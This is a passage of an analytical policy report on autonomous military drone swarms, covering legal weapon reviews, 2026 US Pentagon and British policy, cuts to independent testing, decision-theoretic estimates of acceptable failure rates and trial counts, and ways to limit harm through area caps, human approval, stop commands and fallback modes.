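The law prohibits weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. To judge whether a swarm passes, a reviewer could ask in what wind and jamming, and at what group sizes, it attacked only the chosen targets, what it does when messages stop arriving, and whether the test results come from the version that troops will use. The reviewer doesn't need to know which drone will attack, as long as whichever one attacks hits the chosen target. A reviewer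 who is satisfied only for some conditions can approve the swarm for those alone, for example at sea with no more than eight drones, and these limits then become part of the legal advice.

But a legal review does not cover every safety risk. A swarm whose drones often collide over an empty sea may still be lawful. The rules on choosing targets mainly protect civilians rather than a commander's own troops, so friendly fire needs separate attention. In a letter about the planned revision of the directive, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He also warned that an enemy could trigger such incidents by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon had fielded in haste.

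Lawyers also depend on tests done by others. They can point out that nobody has flown the swarm under jamming, but they cannot calculate its failure rate in those conditions without test flights.

### British policy and the UN talks

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, recognises the risk that some systems will behave unpredictably, particularly in new or complex environments. In a passage quoted by the Lieber Institute, it requires that ways to interpret and understand a system be part of its design throughout its life. It also states that absolute transparency is neither desirable nor practicable.

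The British principles cover AI in defence generally, so they apply to an AI-controlled search swarm even if it is unarmed, while the American directive would not. The directive specifies who must approve a weapon and when, whereas the British policy sets out principles and leaves the tests to other rules. Neither document gives a failure rate or a minimum number of group flights.

The Lieber Institute's article also describes an attempt to turn such principles into an assessment. In 2020, a Swiss government centre for drones and robots supported an ethical assessment of four robotic systems. The evaluators ended up asking how to deal fully with emergent behaviour.

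States discuss autonomous weapons at the UN under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they endorsed non-binding principles that include legal reviews of new weapons and risk assessment during design, testing and deployment. In a 2023 report, their expert group added that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A limit on scale could mean a maximum number of drones, which neither the American directive nor the British policy requires. The states were due to return to the group's work at a review conference in November 2026.

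### What changed in Washington in 2026

In April, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets but did not publish the revised version. Bloomberg obtained the text. According to its report, republished by NDTV, the doctrine says that a human initiates actions in current systems, but it envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

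This doctrine does not change the approval rules. Under the 2023 directive, a swarm that began attacks on its own while a person watched would be an autonomous weapon and need senior approval unless it was purely defensive. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may be true of its current AI, but it does not rule out the future systems described in the doctrine.

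The doctrine also says AI may compare data from several platforms to corroborate information about a target. That works only if the platforms' observations are independent.

In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to create a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to senior leaders. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the manager's small office recommends how to divide money among programmes and is designing a buying process based on rapid testing and fielding. The published list of its tasks doesn't include checking how different services' drones behave together, though the office seems the natural place to do this. The services are to keep most of the money and run most of the programmes.

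MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter in which the office's leaders say that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems expand. These tests and combat results could quickly show which drones are useful, but they are poor sources of failure rates unless somebody also records every launch and failure.

The letter also says that each regional commander should be able to build their own mix of systems. With only six types of drone, commanders could build 57 different mixes of two or more types. A test of one mix may provide little evidence about another.

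Hegseth announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). It would build and supply autonomous systems for all the services. According to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon is to propose a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin work by 1 October. Vincent writes that the command needs authorisation from Congress. The National Law Review says the president can create it under existing law, although some of the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation.

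Weapons for shooting down drones already have faster approval rules. Under a September memo, the services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk (reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). When one part of the government has cleared a component or accepted a test result, others facing the same threat must use that documentation to speed up their own approvals (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. The Pentagon reissued the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

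A swarm of interceptor drones could come under these rules. Reusing test results saves time when two bases use the same interceptor in the same way. Reuse is riskier if approvals for separate components replace a test of the whole swarm. Officials could prevent this by interpreting the word "configuration" in the rules to include the number of drones and the other systems the drones work with.

Congress may write some of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would make the existing review process a legal requirement, set criteria for testing, and create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If that record included the number of flights and which systems flew together, analysts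 could eventually use it to calculate failure rates for particular combinations of systems. The bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

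## How does the uncertainty lead to paralysis or to poorly informed decisions?

Neither American nor British policy sets a maximum failure rate, so officials have to decide for each swarm how much risk is acceptable. That depends on how much the army gains when the swarm works and how much it loses when it fails. Suppose that a successful mission gains 1 unit, perhaps the destruction of one enemy vehicle, and that a mass failure, such as an attack on a friendly column, costs 1,000 units. If a fraction $p$ of missions end in a mass failure and all the others succeed, the average result per mission is

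$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times 1{,}000 = 1 - 1{,}001\,p$$

Deploying the swarm produces a net gain on average only if the failure rate $p$ is below 1/1,001, or about 1 in 1,000. For any gain $G$ and loss $L$, the break-even failure rate is $G/(G+L)$.

Now suppose the swarm has flown 300 trials without a mass failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, and the army would then lose about 9 units per mission. The rate could also be 1 in 10,000, and the army would then gain about 0.9 units per mission. The trials are compatible with both rates, so they don't show whether to deploy. The army would need about 3,000 trials without a mass failure to bring the upper confidence bound down to the break-even rate.

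| Cost of a mass failure | Break-even failure rate | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 1 in 11 | 32 |
| 100 units | 1 in 101 | About 300 |
| 1,000 units | 1 in 1,001 | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 units | 1 in 10,001 | About 30,000 |

If the army could limit the harm from a failing swarm to 100 units, the 300 trials would be about enough. Cutting the possible loss tenfold therefore helps as much as flying ten times as many trials without a failure.

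Expressing enemy vehicles and friendly soldiers in the same units requires a difficult judgement, because there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. If one official considers a mass failure ten times as harmful as another does, that official will also want ten times as many trials, though both may think they are arguing about how reliable the software is.

### The cost of not deploying

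The calculation so far assumes that the army neither gains nor loses anything by leaving the swarm in storage, but usually it would send something else instead. Suppose the same attack with existing weapons leads to an average loss of 4 units, because vehicle crews die or artillery sometimes hits friendly troops. The swarm is then the better choice as long as $1 - 1{,}001\,p$ is above −4, or the failure rate is below about 1 in 200. About 600 trials without a failure would be enough to show that.

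This works only if the swarm replaces those attacks. If commanders use it for attacks they would not otherwise have made, the swarm prevents no losses from existing weapons, and the break-even rate is 1 in 1,000 again.

A rival's lead is harder to include, because it builds up over years rather than during a mission. It was the main argument for Replicator, an American programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones. Kathleen Hicks launched the programme as deputy secretary of defense. In their history of it, *Move Fast and Scale* (Harvard's Belfer Center, 2026), she and Aaron Sherman write that they felt an urgent need to deter China as its forces advanced rapidly. An army that had no swarms when a war began could not quickly gain the years of experience it had missed. But an unreliable swarm would do little to close the gap, and the rival presumably has the same trouble finding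 out how often its own swarms fail.

### Averages, worst cases and further tests

Comparing average results, as above, is called maximising expected value. Strictly, it requires the best estimate of the failure rate, not the upper confidence bound. An observer with no prior knowledge might start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 300 clean trials, they would estimate a 1 in 302 chance of failure on the next mission. The expected result is then a loss of about 2.3 units, so this observer would not deploy either, but they would do so after about 1,000 clean trials in total rather than 3,000. An analyst who has seen the same flights but thinks the earlier evidence is worth more than 700 extra clean trials would deploy now.

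Averages are also misleading when an army could not recover from a single large loss. It can absorb 1,000 small setbacks over several years, but perhaps not one disaster that starts a wider war, even if the total loss is the same.

Decision-makers can avoid this problem with worst-case reasoning, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of deploying is losing 1,000 units and the worst result of staying at home is losing none, the army stays at home, even if the chance of failure is one in a billion. No amount of testing could change that decision. The rule also depends on which outcomes people remember to list. If the artillery that would replace the swarm could hit the same friendly column, both options have the same worst outcome and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. The rule makes most sense when the loss would be irreversible and nobody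 can defend any estimate of its probability.

Officials can also work out whether more testing is worth its cost, which decision theorists call the value of information. Suppose that engineers see a 60% chance that a new swarm has a flaw that causes a mass failure on one mission in 100, and a 40% chance that it is sound. The army has 1,000 missions to fly. A sound swarm would gain 1,000 units. A flawed one would gain about 100 before its first mass failure, after which the army would withdraw it, with a net loss of about 900. The expected value of deploying now is

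$$0.4 \times 1{,}000 - 0.6 \times 900 = -140$$

A flawed swarm has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the army tests first and deploys only after 300 clean trials, the expected value is

$$0.4 \times 1{,}000 - 0.6 \times 0.05 \times 900 = 373$$

The trials are therefore worth up to 373 units, minus their cost. Five trials, about the length of some public demonstrations, would be worth nothing, because even if all five went well, the army would still expect to lose by deploying.

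The result depends heavily on how likely engineers think the flaw is. If they estimate 20% instead of 60%, deploying at once has an expected value of 620 units, and testing first is better only if it uses up fewer than about 210 of the 1,000 missions. At 60%, testing first would be better even if it used up 900. So two officials may disagree about how soon to deploy simply because one thinks a flaw is more likely.

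This method can also mislead, because it only counts information about possibilities that somebody has already listed. The 300 trials might reveal a fault that nobody suspected, but the calculation leaves out the value of finding it. The method therefore undervalues trials in unfamiliar conditions, where surprises are most likely. Officials can also make every further round of tests look worthwhile by ignoring the drawbacks of delay.

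### Paralysis

Decision-makers can become paralysed by demanding proof that testing cannot supply. If a minister wanted 95% confidence that mass failures happen on fewer than one mission in a million, testers would need three million trials without a mass failure. Three swarms each flying five times a day would take almost 550 years. A limit of one in 1,000 is strict but not paralysing, since the same three swarms could fly the 3,000 trials needed in 200 days if the testing were funded.

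Another mistake is to wait without planning to learn anything. A year's delay with no flights leaves the upper bound at 1 in 100, and a software update during that year may make the old trials less relevant. A useful delay starts with deciding how many trials to fly, in what conditions, and which results would lead to approval or rejection.

Most of the many complaints about slow decisions in the Pentagon concern weapons in general. Robertson (2025) writes in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* that more than ten years often pass between signing a contract and getting equipment to troops. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. Neither complaint shows that uncertainty about safety caused the delay.

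Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's November memo on counter-drone weapons comes closer. According to Vincent, Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction". That is sensible in principle, because people easily forget the harm that refusing can do. But if officials record only refusals and delays, they learn nothing about approvals that turned out badly. The memo also covers only counter-drone weapons, not swarms in general.

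There seems to be no public case in which officials held back a finished swarm only because they couldn't estimate its failure rate. Unreported cases may exist, since the Pentagon rarely discusses its reviews, but there is little evidence that uncertainty has paralyzed decisions about swarms.

### What slowed Replicator

Replicator fell short of its target, but mostly for reasons other than this uncertainty. In August 2023 Hicks promised thousands of drones within two years. According to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, by early 2025 the plan was for 2,500 to 3,000 systems, more than half of them Switchblade 600 attack drones, and Congress had agreed to free up half a billion dollars. By the deadline, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds. T.S. Allen, who directed the programme's first phase, said thousands more were on contract, according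 to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). The exact number is classified, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the programme has moved to a new group under Special Operations Command.

The most specific account of the causes comes from the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Responsible Statecraft:

| Reported problem | Type of delay |
|---|---|
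| Some systems were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity | Money and production |
| Some were unfinished or only a concept when officials selected them | Poor selection |
| Some were unreliable | Known faults |
| Some did not fit in with existing command systems | Technical integration |
| The Pentagon struggled to buy software that could command many different drones | A missing capability |

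None of these is a case of officials hesitating over a risk they couldn't measure. The missing software comes closest, because it would have turned separate purchases into a swarm, but it doesn't exist yet, so officials can't refuse to approve it. The Pentagon is now trying to obtain such software through a $100 million orchestrator competition, which TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* describes as continuing parts of earlier programmes.

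Money mattered too. Robertson reports that many officials working on Replicator outside the Pentagon thought it most needed to be larger, with more funding and more weapons on order. The US Navy's work on uncrewed vehicles also had organisational problems. *GAO*, a Maritime Executive article about a separate audit based on 200 interviews with defence officials, lists leadership turnover and changing priorities as the first problem.

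Replicator is weak evidence about swarms. A speaker at a Brookings (2025) event said its drones could operate individually and only potentially as swarms. The Pentagon also wanted them to be "attritable", which the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) uses to mean cheap enough to tolerate a greater risk of losing them. Officials can accept that risk without much study because they would lose only a few cheap aircraft, but that doesn't mean they should accept a similar risk of the drones harming someone else.

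The Replicator programme provides some evidence of poorly informed decisions. An earlier report by the research service, quoted by DefenseScoop, said that some members of Congress had difficulty getting information about the programme. The report warned that this could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had adequately analysed Replicator's capabilities and costs. Congress was therefore funding the drones while some of its members did not know how the Pentagon planned to use them.

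### Decisions made on poor information

The simplest mistake is to treat a clean record as proof of safety, as the pilot at Docklands may have done after more than 30 shows without an incident.

A precise number can be worse than no number if nobody can justify it. Suppose a contractor reports a mass-failure rate of 0.08% per mission. That is just below the break-even rate of 0.1%, so the army would expect to gain about 0.2 units per mission. If the figure came from a simulator that misses half of all failures, the true rate is 0.16% and the army would expect to lose 0.6 units per mission. A minister who sees only "0.08%" cannot tell that the decision depends on the simulator's accuracy. The NASA managers' figure for the space shuttle was similarly unfounded.

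The contractor's number may also leave out failures that nobody has listed. If the listed ones add up to 0.08%, another 0.02% from unlisted ones would cancel the benefit. Nobody can calculate the risk from unlisted failures, but officials can ask how many serious faults in the developer's earlier systems came as a surprise, and they can refuse to deploy when the margin is this narrow.

Pentagon policy in 2026 has made a broader version of the mistake more likely. In a January memo on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he gave no figures to support the comparison. Alignment here roughly means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend. His claim may well be true of an office assistant, whose errors are usually easy to correct. But he applies the same rule to Swarm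 Forge, one of the memo's seven main projects, where a single error could kill friendly troops.

The memo also lists testing and evaluation among possible "blockers", and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth repeated the point in a speech at SpaceX, saying that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy rather than law, so the board might be able to waive some of the directive's testing rules, though there is no public report that it has done so.

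A critic in Inkstick objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts new technology, not by how reliable that technology is. This is slightly unfair, because the memo also orders officials to measure the effect on missions and collect feedback from operators within days. But a programme could do well on all these measures without anyone recording how often its drones fail.

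### Cuts to the independent testing office

In 1983 Congress created a Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. It did so after embarrassing failures that included deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an article by the watchdog group POGO. The office is independent of the service that wants the weapon and reports problems to Congress every year.

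On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian positions and 15 military staff. It had 126 civilian positions at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In the memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. This stopped all work for the office by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research centre, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

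According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office was back to 45 civilian positions by January 2026, but they were spread unevenly across teams. The cyber team had 9 of its former 10, while the land warfare team had 5 of its former 19. Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO's auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. The contract stoppage also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

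Three details matter especially for swarms, all reported in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026):

- The staff pointed to gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that can break up a swarm.
- The reorganisation eliminated the part of the office that handled emerging technologies.
- In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, known as the middle tier of acquisition. Staff feared that the services could use such routes to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires.

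The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some programmes and finished testing others. POGO counts 99 removals, while the net fall was 92, possibly because it didn't subtract newly added programmes.

The office disagrees that its work has suffered. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its acting director writes that it continued to ensure adequate testing. GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon, swarm or otherwise, reaching troops. However, with fewer testers, the office also has fewer people who could confirm such a case. As of May 2026, it had missed a congressional deadline to report on how the reorganisation had affected its testing.

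Officials would have lost little information if the positions that Hegseth cut from the Pentagon's test office had only duplicated tests by the services. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, saw no evidence that the Pentagon had assessed the effects before making the cuts. If they are right, the decision was itself poorly informed, whatever the results.

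### Buying 60,000 drones after 1,858 sorties

The Pentagon is now buying small drones quickly through its Drone Dominance Program, which holds competitions called Gauntlets where military operators fly drones from many companies. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone in the second Gauntlet, and that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. It wants more than 200,000 by 2027.

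That is an average of 81 sorties for each type. Even if every sortie had succeeded, the failure rate for a typical drone could still be about 3.6%. The earlier example had far more trials, 3,000, but the cases are very different because these are mostly one-way attack drones and Harper mentions no test of them as a swarm. If a failed drone does roughly as much harm as a successful one does good, the break-even failure rate is 50%, and 81 sorties are plenty to check that the drones stay below it. An attack on the wrong people would do far more harm, so that risk needs its own tests.

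The competitions also suggest that buying early can help an army learn. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% of the drones reached 10 km, but in the second, held later the same year, all 11 types evaluated at long distance reached 15 km. Some of this improvement may be because different companies and drones took part. Range is also easy to measure, and a shortfall is obvious straight away, but a rare interaction failure might not show up even in ten Gauntlets.

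The danger would come later, if a software update turned these drones into a swarm, as an update may do with Auterion's drones in Ukraine. Soldiers would already trust the drones, and officials might see the update as a small change, even though it would increase the possible loss from one drone to a whole group.

### The case for fielding faster

Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn make one of the more careful arguments for speed in *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*. They write that when the United States had an unchallenged lead in technology, the main risks in buying weapons were spending too much or moving too fast for the armed services, but that the greater risk now is falling behind, especially behind China. They therefore support Hegseth's aim to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", which means accepting more disappointing purchases so that troops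 don't go to war with outdated equipment. Horowitz worked on Replicator as a Pentagon official, so he knows the delays first-hand but is not a neutral observer of it.

This exchange works when skipping a step risks only money. But if the army skips group flights, interaction failures will happen on operations and may kill the soldiers the faster purchase was supposed to protect. The army then increases both risks at once. Hegseth's preference for an "85 percent solution" available today is similarly ambiguous. A drone with 85% of its planned range may be very useful, but a swarm that avoids a mass failure on only 85% of its missions would be useless in most roles. Dumbacher and colleagues accept part of this objection, warning that the reforms will fail if they undermine the testing that shows whether weapons work.

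*Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026) offers a stronger argument for deploying swarms quickly. Ryan quotes Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that newer technology sometimes overtakes a drone before the army has finished buying it. If an army spends 200 days flying 3,000 trials, the enemy may therefore learn to defeat the software before the trials are over.

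The trials are still necessary, because outdated evidence about the old version doesn't make the newer one safe. Brovdi's situation also differs from the Pentagon's. Ukraine loses soldiers every day with its existing weapons, so waiting does serious harm, and Ukraine can reasonably accept a higher failure rate. An army at peace loses little on any given day by keeping a swarm on the test range. Supporters of speed could reply that nobody knows when peace will end. That is a good reason to buy some swarms early and train with them, but a weaker reason to approve every armed use in advance.

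### The case for waiting

Critics of the Pentagon's approach mostly argue for independent testing rather than for holding back swarms. In a letter published by her office, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) told Hegseth that the cuts to the testing office would lead to service members' deaths and waste taxpayers' money. Nobody has yet been able to check the prediction about deaths.

William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, gives more specific reasons in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. He says the Air Force's own testers may find a fault but lack the influence to get it fixed, whereas the press and Congress pay attention to the independent office's annual report. He also expects the need for expert testers to grow as weapons use more AI and complex software. This argument fits swarms well, because a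 developer with a product to sell has little reason to look for failures that appear only in large groups. But if an independent office tested the brigade's scout, striker and interceptor one at a time, it could add months of delay and still miss how they behave together.

GAO's annual assessment suggests that some early caution can save time later. According to its subtitle, requiring mature technologies "could enable" a shift to rapid delivery. Replicator partly supports this, since officials had selected systems that turned out to be unfinished, but a swarm built from mature parts may still be unreliable.

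In *New Pentagon Drone Program Needs to Avoid Replicating Past Mistakes*, Clark and Patt argue that the Pentagon should field uncrewed vehicles on the assumption that human operators will make up for the limits of the software, rather than choose between full autonomy now and waiting for it. The Navy took a similar approach with its large Orca submarine. When patrols of several months proved infeasible without a lot of human support, it gave the Orca shorter trips to lay mines. In a swarm, operators can make up for a slow search or a poor choice of route, but they may not be able to correct fifty drones that go wrong within ten seconds. An army could still begin with unarmed searches over open water, where the break-even failure rate is much higher, and use those flights as evidence for the next decision. The flights would provide evidence mainly about faults in radio links and spacing, and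 very little about how the drones choose targets.

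## How can the damage from an unforeseen failure be limited?

An army can make sure that a failure does little harm by starting with unarmed searches over open water. It can also limit an armed swarm, for example by capping the area it covers or the weapons it carries. Unlike tests, such limits can help against failures that nobody has listed, and they reduce the number of trials an army needs, as the break-even example showed.

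### What determines the damage

Scharre writes that a weapon's damage potential (the harm it could do before anyone stops it) depends on how dangerous its warhead and type of target are, how long people take to correct a failure, how fast it attacks, how many weapons it carries and how far it can travel. A military also has to count every identical weapon in use, because a software fault in one is probably in all of them.

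He compares four weapons that attack radars. All use the same sensor and software and share a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM is a missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar. The Harpy is a loitering munition, which circles over a wide area until it finds a radar and then dives into it. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base.

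| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong attacks before someone can step in | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes | 1 | Fire no more |
| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours | 1 for each Harpy already launched | Launch no more, but perhaps not recall those in the air |
| Drone that asks before each attack | Hours | 1 | Refuse the next attack |
| Drone that does not ask | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles | Possibly nothing until it returns |

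All four may be equally likely to mistake a given object for a target, but the Harpy has over 30 times as long as the HARM to come across such an object. The drone that attacks without human approval can then repeat the mistake.

For a swarm, a rough upper limit on the number of wrong targets $W$ is

$$W \le \min(Nm,\; Nrt,\; K)$$

Here $N$ is the number of drones with the fault, $m$ the number of weapons on each, $r$ the number of attacks each makes per minute, and $t$ the number of minutes before someone stops them. $K$ is the number of objects within reach that the drones could mistake for targets.

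A new limit reduces the number of wrong targets a swarm could hit only if it is tighter than the existing limits, though a looser one is still useful as a backup. Suppose twenty drones carry four weapons each, and each drone attacks once a minute. If the operator needs three minutes to stop them, they could hit 60 wrong targets. With one weapon each, they could hit only 20, and cutting the delay to two minutes would make no difference because every drone would already have used its weapon. If only six vehicles in the area could be mistaken for targets, the maximum would be six.

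If five brigades fly the same software, $N$ is 100 rather than 20. The fault might not appear in all five swarms at once, but someone must be able to ground the other four quickly after the first fails.

### Six limits and their costs

| Limit | Military cost | Does it work without communications? |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Targets just outside it escape | Yes, if each drone knows its own position |
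| Time in the air | Less time to search or wait | Yes, with a clock on each drone |
| Number of drones | Less ground covered, fewer spares | Yes, because it applies at launch |
| Weapons per drone | More drones or more trips | Yes, even if the software fails |
| Type of target | Other enemy targets escape | Yes, but it relies on the recognition software |
| Human approval | Delay, and lost targets when the link fails | No |

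An area limit fails if the enemy feeds the drones false positions, or if the faulty software also enforces the boundary. A separate containment system helps with the software problem. Saab's *BlueBear successfully demonstrates autonomous containment technology for the RAF* describes a British project called CURBER that aims to keep drones inside a set area even after a malfunction, and to keep the drones in a swarm apart. The announcement, which Defence Online published in July 2025, does not include the number of drones or the malfunctions tested, so it is weak evidence that containment works for a swarm.

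The boundary also needs a margin. A drone that cuts its motors at a height of 120 m while flying at 20 m/s takes about five seconds to fall and could land about 100 m farther on, ignoring wind and air resistance. If the drones turn back instead of falling, a group may turn at the same edge and crowd together.

Limiting a drone's flying time also limits the area it can reach. At 20 m/s, a drone with 320 seconds of flying time can get at most 6.4 km from its launch point, and halving the time cuts the area it can reach to a quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that in a Swedish test in early 2026, a drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked the targets it found, and attacked an armoured engineering vehicle, all in under 320 seconds. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes the drone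 as relying on a human-drawn map, so people had apparently chosen where it could operate.

The Swedish drone didn't need a radio link to finish the mission, which suggests that limits on area and target type can work under jamming. But the test also relied on a standby pilot, who would have needed a working link to take over. It involved only one drone and one attack, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether anyone tried to make the drone cross its boundary.

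Limits on the number of drones and the weapons they carry are the hardest for a software fault to bypass. A drone that carries one warhead cannot attack twice, whatever its software does. One-way attack drones already have this limit, but a large group of them can still do a lot of damage.

A limit on target type is much weaker, because the software that applies it may be the part that is failing. Allowing a swarm to attack only tanks doesn't protect an ambulance that it mistakes for a tank. The limit still helps when it excludes a whole class of victims. Scharre doubts that weapons that select people as targets on their own would have much military use, because people on foot move slowly enough for an operator to approve each attack.

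### What human approval adds

Scharre compares a person who approves each attack to a circuit breaker in a financial market, because that person can refuse the next attack after a mistake. The person has less opportunity to do this when one approval covers a whole phase of a mission, as it did near Delhi.

Requiring an operator to approve each target hampers the drones less if the approval comes early. CSIS reports that onboard recognition software lets drones lock onto targets up to 2 km away. If the operator approves the target at that distance, jamming the link afterwards won't stop the attack. But a drone flying at 20 m/s then takes 100 seconds to arrive, and an ambulance may pull up beside the target in that time.

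Jamming doesn't always cut off every operator. Scharre notes that capable militaries can use links that resist jamming over short distances, so the person who approves attacks could sit in a nearby vehicle instead of at a distant base. That person would lose some of the protection that drones are meant to provide.

Some systems have a central program that enforces the limits. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarm control* describes one that applies rules on timing and authority to a whole fleet. Each drone also needs its own copy of those rules, because jamming could cut it off from both the central program and its operator.

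### Stop commands

An operator with a good view of the target can sometimes stop an attack very late. Scharre retells a case from the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. The crew of an American F-15E was using a weapon's camera to guide it towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

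The officer had nine seconds to watch one picture. In the same time, an operator watching five drones attack five targets would have less than two seconds per picture. Scharre warns that the ability to intervene can be an illusion of control if the system acts faster than a person can react.

The stop command also has to reach every drone. If each drone received only 60% of its messages, as in the flights by Phillips and colleagues, a command sent once to 50 drones would reach about 30. If the operator's station sent it five times and the losses were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one drone missed every copy. Sending it ten times would reduce this chance to about 0.5%, but that would take five seconds at two messages per second, and jamming could still block every copy.

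A partial stop may be worse than none, because if 30 drones brake and 20 fly on, the moving ones may hit those that have stopped. Testers therefore need to send the stop command to the full group at its normal spacing, in wind and with some messages missing. Seeing one drone stop correctly 300 times provides almost no evidence about the risk of such collisions.

Scharre points out that most weapons people now supervise in this way sit on ships, bases and vehicles, where the crew is connected to the weapon by wire and can physically disable it. People supervising a drone in flight do not have this simpler backup.

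### Automatic fallback modes

A fallback mode is what a drone does by itself when something goes wrong, such as losing its link. Scharre distinguishes three sets of rules for armed vehicles that lose contact:

- **Fail-safe:** the vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already approved, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming.
- **Fail-dangerous:** it also attacks only approved targets, but may use limited lethal force to defend itself.
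- **Fail-deadly:** it may attack new targets without asking anyone.

Under fail-deadly rules, an enemy who jams the link removes the human limit just when the operator can no longer see what the swarm is doing. Under fail-safe rules, the enemy can stop new attacks by jamming the link. Fail-dangerous rules, which may seem a reasonable compromise for one vehicle, are riskier in a swarm because a drone that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an attacker could share that warning and lead the others to open fire.

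The drones also need a rule for detecting when they have lost contact. The operator's station can send a permission signal twice a second, and each drone can stop after missing several in a row. If 40% of the signals are missed at random, a drone that stops after eight misses has about a 37% chance of stopping by mistake during a ten-minute flight. In a group of 20, at least one almost certainly will. Waiting for 20 misses makes such mistakes very rare, but a drone that has really lost contact then flies 200 m in the ten seconds before it stops.

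Fallback modes can also protect against faults on board. Uncrewed Systems Technology describes separate logic that monitors the mission computer and can switch to a safe mode that cuts off the AI. In a swarm, neighbouring drones have to detect this switch, since the affected drone may stop reacting to them as usual.

A fallback that works for one drone can be dangerous when many use it, as with the return-home command at Docklands. Landing can also cause harm when the drones carry explosives. Scharre notes that a weapon that no longer responds to commands can disrupt operations without attacking anyone, as a minefield does.

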